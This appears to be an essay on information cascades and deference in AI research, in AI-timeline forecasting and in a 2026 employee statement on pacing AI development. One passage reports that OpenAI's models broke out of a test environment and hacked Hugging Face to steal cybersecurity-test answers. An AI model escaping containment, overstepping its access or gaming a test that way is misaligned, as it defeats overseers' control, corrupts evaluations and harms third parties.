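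Stelmakh and colleagues list several possibilities that the trial could not rule out. A reviewer with a middling score might have more influence when opening a discussion than one with an extreme score. Some of the papers may not have been truly borderline, since area chairs later classed only 30% of them that way, though they did so for just 18% of other papers. Critics who opened a discussion also tended to raise their scores slightly, which could have suggested to the other reviewers that the paper was better than they had thought. In that case, a paper would do better with a critic opening the discussion, as the acceptance rates weakly suggest.

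Cascade theory also gives a reason to expect a null result here. The reviewers had all written down their opinions and could read everyone else's, so whoever spoke first added little new information. The trial therefore tested whether speaking order has an effect of its own. It does not show that reviewers would stay independent if they saw a colleague's score before writing their own review.

Reviewers' scores did converge in both groups. The spread of scores for a paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average hardly changed. The reviewers may have corrected each other's mistakes or only compromised. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital care, by Hofer and colleagues, in which discussion brought pairs of reviewers closer together but did not make separate pairs agree with each other any more often. Three reviewers who end a discussion with the same score may therefore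 be little more reliable than three who still differ.

Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees of three reviewers, using the split between shared and personal opinion in the real 2014 NeurIPS scores. Two simulated committees agreed on about 63% of accepted papers, while real committees agreed on about half, in 2014 and again in 2021. The 2014 sample was small enough for the gap to be chance. But the gap would also be expected if reviewers on the same committee had influenced each other, because some of the opinion they appeared to share would then be particular to that committee.

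### Do posts on X make papers famous?

Many researchers hear of a paper on X before any conference has judged it. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied the accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly post new papers to large followings. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers, about five a day. Half of the shared papers had been on arXiv for less than 24 hours. AK and Komatsuzaki can't have been reacting to citations when they shared those papers, but they also had little time to check the results.

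For each shared paper, the researchers looked for an unshared one from the same year and the same conference or journal. The two papers also had to be similar in the number and prominence of their authors. A program then compared titles and abstracts to find the closest match in topic. This gave 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki.

| Account | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers |
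|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 |

The gap could arise because the posts brought readers, or because the accounts picked papers that would have done well anyway. Weissburg and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing review scores, available for 939 pairs, and found no significant difference. Using the scores to adjust for hidden differences in quality reduced the estimated effect of sharing but did not remove it.

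That check is weaker than it looks because Cortes and Lawrence found that accepted papers' scores did not predict their later citations. Two papers with equal scores may therefore not be equally likely to be cited. Someone who scans new papers every day may notice what reviewers' scores miss, such as a useful dataset or a topic that is about to become popular. The accounts may also choose papers that people are already discussing. They could settle the matter by listing twenty papers they were willing to share, tossing a coin to decide whether to share each one, and comparing citations two years later.

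Scientists in other fields have run trials of this kind. Thomy Tonia and colleagues randomly chose which articles from a public health journal to promote on social media, and found no significant effect on downloads or citations. Trevor Branch and ten other life scientists with large Twitter followings repeatedly picked five articles from the same journal and month and tweeted one at random. The tweeted articles got several times as many downloads as the other four right after the tweets. Three years later they had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial in thoracic surgery reported a clear gain in citations after a year, but a later reanalysis disputed it.

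Given these trials, much of the gap in the AI data probably comes from selection. Posts could still have an effect in AI, where researchers publish faster, depend more on preprints and follow accounts that cover the whole field. In Branch's trial the posts reached readers, but few of them seem to have been people who would go on to cite the paper. A larger share of an AI account's followers may be researchers working on the same problems.

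Evidence from medicine also suggests that attention on Twitter often follows attention elsewhere. In a sample of 4,895 Spanish papers, *Influencing factors of Twitter mentions of scientific papers* (Dorta-González, 2022) found that news coverage was about six times as strongly associated with tweets as expert recommendations were. This is only an association, and the sample deliberately included many papers on COVID-19. Still, news coverage of a paper and a surge of tweets about it may not be independent recommendations.

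The two AI accounts also overlap, with AK sharing 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared. They may have similar taste, read the same lists of new papers or follow each other, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Whatever the reason, a paper that both accounts share has not received two independent endorsements.

### What visible popularity does to success

Later readers can see a paper's citations, likes and downloads, and may choose what to read because of them. Nobody can rerun 2017 to see whether the same papers would become famous. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment, known as Music Lab, that approximated such a rerun with songs.

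More than 14,000 people visited a website offering 48 songs by little-known bands. They could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads, so any difference between them came from chance and from people influencing each other.

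Visible downloads made success more unequal: popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. They also made success less predictable, because different songs did well in different worlds. One song, ranked 26th of the 48 by the people who chose independently, came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects grew when the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs were in between and could do well or badly.

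A small model shows how one cause can produce both effects. It starts with two equally good papers, each with one citation. Each of the next 100 authors cites one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. Every possible split, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely. About half the time, one paper gets at least three quarters of the new citations. If the authors tossed coins instead, a split that lopsided would happen less than once in a million tries. Anyone looking at the final count would naturally suppose that the more-cited paper was better.

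Popularity should mislead researchers less than music listeners where results are easy to test. Listeners have no need to be right about a song, but a researcher who builds on a bad method eventually finds out, and code and benchmarks let others check a result, as they did with AlexNet. However, a song takes three minutes to judge, and the Music Lab visitors had only 48 to look through. Readers facing tens of thousands of papers a month can't sample them all, so they depend far more on whatever list puts some of them at the top. Authors also have reasons to cite a famous paper that have nothing to do with its quality, such as a reviewer expecting to see it.

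In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed some visitors the download ranking in reverse order. Many songs falsely shown as popular became more popular, but the very best songs gradually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall. If research works similarly, an outstanding paper that everyone overlooks at first will probably be found in time. Among merely decent papers, which are much more common, early luck could decide which ones people read and cite, and a high citation count would then be weak evidence that one is better than another.

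## Are shared views on AI timelines and risk a cascade?

People who forecast when AI will match human workers, or whether it will cause a catastrophe, may wait decades to learn if they were right, so they have more reason to lean on one another than researchers who can test a method. Many of them belong to a small AI safety community that talks on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.)

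Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people in the community who quote an AI timeline have worked it out for themselves. They might then be treating each other's timelines as independent evidence, when all of it "stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". He feared that hearing the same answer repeatedly would lead the community to think it had more or less settled the question.

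A commenter on Clarke's post described a similar case from 2018, when more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted believed it, and those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The opinions therefore all came from one person, whose prediction proved correct when AI passed the threshold about a year later.

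Shared views on AI timelines and risk are not a cascade in the strict sense, because a date or a probability can take any value and so reveals more than a yes-or-no choice. Clarke's worry is closer to Eyster and Rabin's model, in which naive followers treat every number they hear as new evidence.

### Two numbers for one question

Clarke asks people to distinguish between two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe from her own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. Her all-things-considered view is what she believes after adjusting, and it is normally the better guide to her decisions. But reporting her all-things-considered view causes problems when the listener mistakes it for an independent impression.

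Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have independent impressions of 60%, 20% and 10% that AI will do most office work by 2035. The average is 30%. They then speak in turn, each stating the average of their own impression and the numbers already given. Ann says 60%, Bob 40% and Carol about 37%. An outsider who averages these statements gets about 46%, with two thirds of the weight on Ann's impression. This happens without carelessness or deceit, because no one says whether their number is an independent impression or already includes other people's numbers.

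Some forecasters now try to prevent deference cascades. In March 2026, a commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimated about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. To avoid starting a cascade, the commenter gave figures that were nearly independent of other experts' views, and added that deferring to those experts would not lengthen the estimate by much.

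Clarke counts a view as an independent impression even if someone else's argument convinced you of it, and he reserves "deference" for adopting a conclusion out of trust. But another commenter on his post pointed out that the two are hard to tell apart in your own thinking. You may believe the technical reasons persuaded you when you mostly trusted the speaker, who may also have left out the counterarguments.

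### Whom forum users say they follow

To find out who the ten people were, Clarke ran a survey with his post, and 91 forum users answered it in October 2022. Each named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* reported the results in March 2023. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, followed by many others who were named less often.

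So a few names did dominate, and Clarke put three of them, Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, in a single cluster because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments. He also suspected that some people in the long tail deferred to the leading names. But the leading names didn't agree. Cotra's median that year was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected such systems before the end of the decade, so people who deferred to one or the other would have ended up with very different timelines.

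The large number of respondents who said they relied on themselves may be inflated. Respondents were volunteers, people on these forums take pride in thinking for themselves, and one commenter suggested that the chart shows whom people claim to defer to. Respondents also used their own standards for how much work makes a view independent. Someone who read Cotra's report and changed one input could honestly say either that they deferred to Cotra or that they relied on themselves.

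Few respondents deferred to Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, or to the surveys of academic AI researchers. These forum users had mostly not taken their beliefs from the wider field.

### The argument over Yudkowsky

Deference may be more dangerous on risk than on timelines, as risk estimates run from near zero to near certainty. Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop the argument that misaligned AI could kill everyone, and his April 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity" treated this outcome as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky himself had often warned against too much deference.

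Garfinkel based his case on Yudkowsky's track record. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI arrived first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power, whereas AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing and data. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky.

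He worried about "deference cascades", in which newcomers adopt their alarm from people who had adopted it from someone else. His best evidence was the reaction to the essay, which shook many readers despite containing no substantial new argument. He couldn't imagine the same text having that effect under another name. This shows that Yudkowsky's opinion moved people by itself. It doesn't show that they overreacted, since someone losing hope after studying a problem for twenty years is itself evidence.

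Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. People who never made bold claims have no embarrassing ones on record. Marking down those who did would shift influence to people who mostly repeat the consensus, so others would be deferring to people who were themselves deferring. Ngo also thought that the community's long drift towards Yudkowsky's views was better evidence about him than anything on Garfinkel's list. That drift is good evidence only if people came to those views independently. If many moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel believed, citing the drift in Yudkowsky's favour counts his opinion twice.

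Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's strengths against his mistakes, so his main conclusion lacked support. He still denied that inventing an idea makes someone the best judge of it. The first person to suspect that the coronavirus escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the most reliable judge today of whether it did, and people who adopt an idea early may have done so before the evidence supported it.

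Much of the rest of the dispute was about whether the exact number matters. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. For anyone who adopts that figure, preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with more than half for someone who puts AI doom below 50%. Ngo replied that people shouldn't borrow numbers question by question. He would instead ask what each thinker's whole outlook recommends, and divide his effort among the outlooks according to how much he trusts each. Shah agreed that this was reasonable, but noted that cutting one outlook's weight from 50% to 30% still moves a fifth of the resources.

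Ngo's method helps avoid double-counting because it would count ten people who share Yudkowsky's outlook as one outlook.

### What people lose by ignoring experts

The case for deference is strong. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* argued that nobody, however clever, has time to form careful views on everything important. Refusing to defer also throws information away. Suppose an amateur's own estimate of a date typically misses by ten years and an expert's by five, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two gives the expert's estimate 80% of the weight and typically misses by about 4.5 years. Copying the expert outright adds only about half a year to that error, while ignoring the expert more than doubles it.

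The amateur therefore gains little by thinking for herself, but other people might gain more if she did. If a thousand amateurs copy the expert, an outsider who averages their answers still misses by five years. If they instead report their own estimates, with errors that have a correlation of 0.1, those estimates are as informative as about ten independent ones, and their average misses by about 3.2 years. As in Banerjee's restaurant example, each person's best choice leaves the group with less information.

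There is good evidence that pooling forecasts improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but the crowds were biased in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration overall does not rule out a shared bias on one subject.

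*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes how the case for deference can go too far. Its author was so impressed by better-informed forecasters that they considered, half joking, rolling a die to choose whose timeline to adopt. They rejected this partly because there is no neutral way to defer. Choosing superforecasters, people with excellent records of short-range prediction, favors track record, while choosing the heads of AI companies favors inside information. Pooling forecasts also helps only to the extent that the forecasters are independent. The author now recommends "mindful" deference, which means learning why experts believe what they do before relying on them.

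### How the forecasts turned out

Checking past forecasts against what happened is a better test of a shared view than arguing about who copied whom. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Nobody can score that answer until AGI arrives or progress stalls. It has also become harder to say what counts as "current approaches", since the labs now combine larger models with reinforcement learning.

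The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average or median probabilities that each group assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
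| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On climate technology, however, they expected too much. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected more change than superforecasters did, so the AI experts' greater accuracy may reflect optimism about their own field as much as insight into it.

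Forecasts were also too low in earlier contests on AI benchmarks, which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021. Accounts differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the superforecasters missed by the widest margin and were still too cautious in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the experts missed by more than the superforecasters.

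Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has put similar questions to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was about 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 researchers for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

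Todd (2026) compared this and other forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He serves on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since summer 2025. He included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most of the panel's. The table adds figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviewed a separate set of forecasts.

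| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI Impacts) | about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, at end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, at end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
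| Combined yearly sales rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath at end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test, at end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |

Todd found that company leaders, by contrast, were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. He also cites an estimate that progress has run at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, although the scenario underestimated the largest company's sales. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the finding that others were too cautious fits his own view, but the outcomes in the table don't depend on his opinion.

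### Why did separate groups make the same mistake?

The groups that underestimated AI did not all get their views from one another. Forum users gave little weight to Metaculus or to surveys of researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so they can hardly have taken their views from the people who developed those ideas. Superforecasters and AI experts talked to one another during the 2022 tournament, but their probabilities stayed far apart. The general public, which presumably reads none of these sources, also underestimated AI.

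Separate cascades should err in different directions, because each depends on who happened to speak first. If four groups were each equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would err on the same side only one time in eight. A cause that pushed every group the same way would produce that result every time. The pattern is therefore about eight times as likely under a common cause as under separate cascades, or somewhat less if news and gossip connected the groups.

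Todd's account of his own errors suggests that the common cause was a tendency to extend progress in equal steps, when early progress on many tests is closer to equal multiples. Suppose AI scored 2% on a test last year and 4% this year. Someone who adds two points a year expects 10% after three more years, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling predicts 32%. People who add the same number of points each year will all predict too low a score, even if they never consult one another.

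A second habit is to distrust a sudden acceleration. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd placed many of his early 2025 forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. The good forecast in the table fits this explanation, because people made it when the evidence of faster progress was already visible. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 came within a point of the actual score.

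LEAP's members have also adjusted their views, though not by much. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, the experts' average rating of AI's expected importance in 2040 rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring wave, which closed in May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Members were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so they had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and a panel that has been slow to expect progress might be slow to recognise it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* report later waves, which covered risks and benefits.

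Other groups give much earlier dates, although their definitions differ. Leaders of frontier labs expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger in the AI safety community, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. A field-wide cascade would not leave gaps of twenty years between groups. A cascade could still explain agreement within a single group, and so could incentives, because lab leaders have investors to persuade.

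Alexander partly relies on METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, which LEAP's members also had. Anyone can check this shared evidence, but it is a single graph. If METR's software tasks are a poor guide to office work in general, many timelines that now look independent will be wrong together, and this time they could all be too early.

### Risk has no scoreboard

Nobody can yet score estimates of catastrophe this way. About 40% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, so the field as a whole has no agreement for a cascade to explain. The survey that found many experts unfamiliar with AI safety also found that the least familiar were the least worried. Perhaps the arguments are persuasive, or perhaps people who are already worried seek them out and join a community that shares their worry. A single survey can't distinguish these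 explanations, and the second would make agreement among people who know the arguments much less informative than it looks.

The 2022 tournament came closer to a test, because the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposing views spend months trying to persuade each other. They barely changed their minds, which is the opposite of a cascade. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. One of the groups must be badly wrong, but their record so far doesn't show which, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

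More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise concern about AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

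## What does a statement signed by a thousand AI workers show?

People sign petitions in public, often knowing who has already signed, whereas surveys and tournaments usually collect opinions in confidence. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international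 coordination to pace automated research*.

Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gives a count of 1,293 signers on the morning of 30 July, and Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development* gives 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day. Most signers had decided before publication or within hours of it, so later news coverage can't explain much of the support. But the organisers had circulated the statement privately beforehand, and they may have told people who else was signing.

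### Who signed

GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the first-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The table combines that list with Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's employees who signed, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask divided slightly later counts of signers by the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers on the first day | Anonymous signers | Signers as a share of staff |
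|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | no estimate |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 (24%) | about 4% |

Google's true share is lower than 1.9%, because the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind and some of the signers work elsewhere in Google. The named signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but also recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people know how close the companies are to automating research.

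### What might make someone sign

Outsiders take insiders' warnings seriously because insiders may have seen things outsiders haven't. On the first day 70 signers left comments, and a few described what they had seen. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote that the models do more of the work every month and have greatly sped up his team's progress. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude instructions and lets it run the experiments. These comments give outsiders new evidence, although both come from the same company. Most of the other comments are arguments about competition and the need to coordinate, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them.

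Signers also reacted to public news. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Outsiders interviewed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) linked the alarm inside the labs to both this breach and a general unease. Signers who were responding to the breach were relying on the same public evidence, and colleagues also see the same internal results. If the signers' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, their thousand opinions provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

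Some people may have signed because their leaders did. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. Amodei had signed, and Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees of either company therefore risked little by signing. Anthropic may also attract people who were already worried about AI, which would raise its rate without any pressure from above. The 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic are some evidence against loyalty as the main motive, because an anonymous signature can't win a manager's favour.

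Signatures from Meta are more informative. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed. Suppose that, at a lab whose leaders have signed, 20% of worried employees sign and so do 5% of unworried ones. A signature there multiplies the odds that the signer is worried by four. At a lab whose chief executive disagrees, the figures might be 6% and 0.5%, and a signature would multiply the odds by twelve. Criticism of one's own employer is also informative. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

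Some critics suspected that established labs wanted rules that would keep out newcomers, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky pointed out that the companies could just stop. The signers' answer is that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), an engineer at Google, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. Their sincerity doesn't show that they reached their views independently, because people in a cascade are sincere too.

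Signing together is also safer than speaking alone, because one name among 1,134 attracts little attention, while an employee who publishes a warning by herself may damage her career. The time of each signature would show how much this mattered, since people who signed before any famous name had joined took more of a risk than those who signed after the chief scientists. Signatures from before OpenAI disclosed the breach would also show concern that the news didn't cause. Readers can't work out the order of signing from the public list, which starts with the best-known people and puts most of the anonymous ones at the end. The organisers probably have the times.

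### Mild wording gets more signatures

A person can sign a mild text without being very worried. thezvi praised the organisers for finding words that said as much as possible without losing signers. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and did not mention extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, criticised the wording because he thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean security failures like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers meant the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought that was right for a statement meant to attract broad support.

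The signers disagreed widely in their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "conflicted". They could all sign the same text because it could be read in different ways, much as, on one account, countries could agree in Cairo in 1994 on terms that each read differently.

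A longer list of signatures can therefore carry less information per signature. Suppose 90% of the staff who think a catastrophe is likely agree with a mild statement, and so do 70% of those who think the risk is remote. Learning that someone agrees then multiplies the odds that they are in the worried group by only about 1.3. If a call for an immediate halt won over 30% of the worried group and 1% of the others, each signature would multiply those odds by 30, but the list would be much shorter.

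A company can also back several mild statements at once. That same week, 235 companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI backed both that letter and "Pacing the Frontier", whereas Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government could protect open models today and still prepare to slow the most advanced research. But backing both makes it harder to tell from either endorsement what OpenAI would do if the two aims conflicted.

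### Letting people know what others think

A statement can change what people do even if they learn nothing about AI from it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, in both the US and China, see that the others also want to slow down.

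People might not see this already because of what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens had opposed their governments in private while supporting them in public, so each of them underestimated how many others felt the same.

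Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately doubt a view but think most others hold it. In the early 1990s Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed other students were. Pluralistic ignorance can look like a cascade from outside, but people who falsify their preferences still trust their own judgment and hide what they think.

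In Kuran's account of revolutions, whether people speak up depends on how many others each of them needs to see do so first. Suppose ten engineers all privately want a way to slow AI down. One will sign a statement whatever happens, another will sign once it has one name, another once it has two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up signing. But if the engineer who needed one name were slightly more nervous and needed two, the list would stop at a single name, even though nobody's opinion of AI had changed. An outsider comparing the two lists would conclude that the first group was far more worried.

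Organisers can avoid this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once, so nobody has to go first in public. They can also accept anonymous signatures, which make joining less risky, but then colleagues learn less about who agrees with them.

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to end this sort of ignorance with an open letter. The Pentagon wanted their companies to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the employees wrote that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each afraid that its rival would yield, and that this could work only while staff at each company were unsure of the other's position. The letter began with about 200 names, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of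 Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Because the letter asked the employees' own companies to refuse a contract, signing it was probably harder than signing "Pacing the Frontier", which asked nothing of its signers' employers.

It isn't clear that "Pacing the Frontier" uncovered hidden agreement in the same way. It surprised some outsiders. thezvi took it as a sign that support for such measures was stronger than people had thought, and Daniel Kokotajlo became more hopeful that the world would choose to slow down. But staff may already have known that their colleagues agreed. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four, which suggests that they were already discussing their fears. Researchers could measure pluralistic ignorance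 directly by asking employees, in confidence, what they think and what share of their colleagues they expect to agree.

The statement may have made rival labs more confident that the others would join a coordinated slowdown, even if employees learned nothing about one another from it. In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to keep a safety commitment, each should keep it only if it thinks the other probably will, and a public statement can make that seem more likely.

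A statement can also create pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their colleagues believe. About 96% of the staff at the three largest sources of signatures did not sign, though Neel Nanda, a Google researcher who did, was pleased to see a "consensus across labs". A petition counts only the supporters who sign, so the list would be equally long if every employee were worried and 4% signed, or if only 4% were worried and all of them signed. An Anthropic employee who thinks the fears are overblown might see the list and conclude that she is almost alone, even if half her colleagues agree with her.

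### Three other statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists three more of Anthropic's leaders among the signers. The statement made it hard to dismiss the risk as a worry of outsiders, because the heads of three rival labs had signed it. But it did not commit them to any action, and all three went on building more powerful models.

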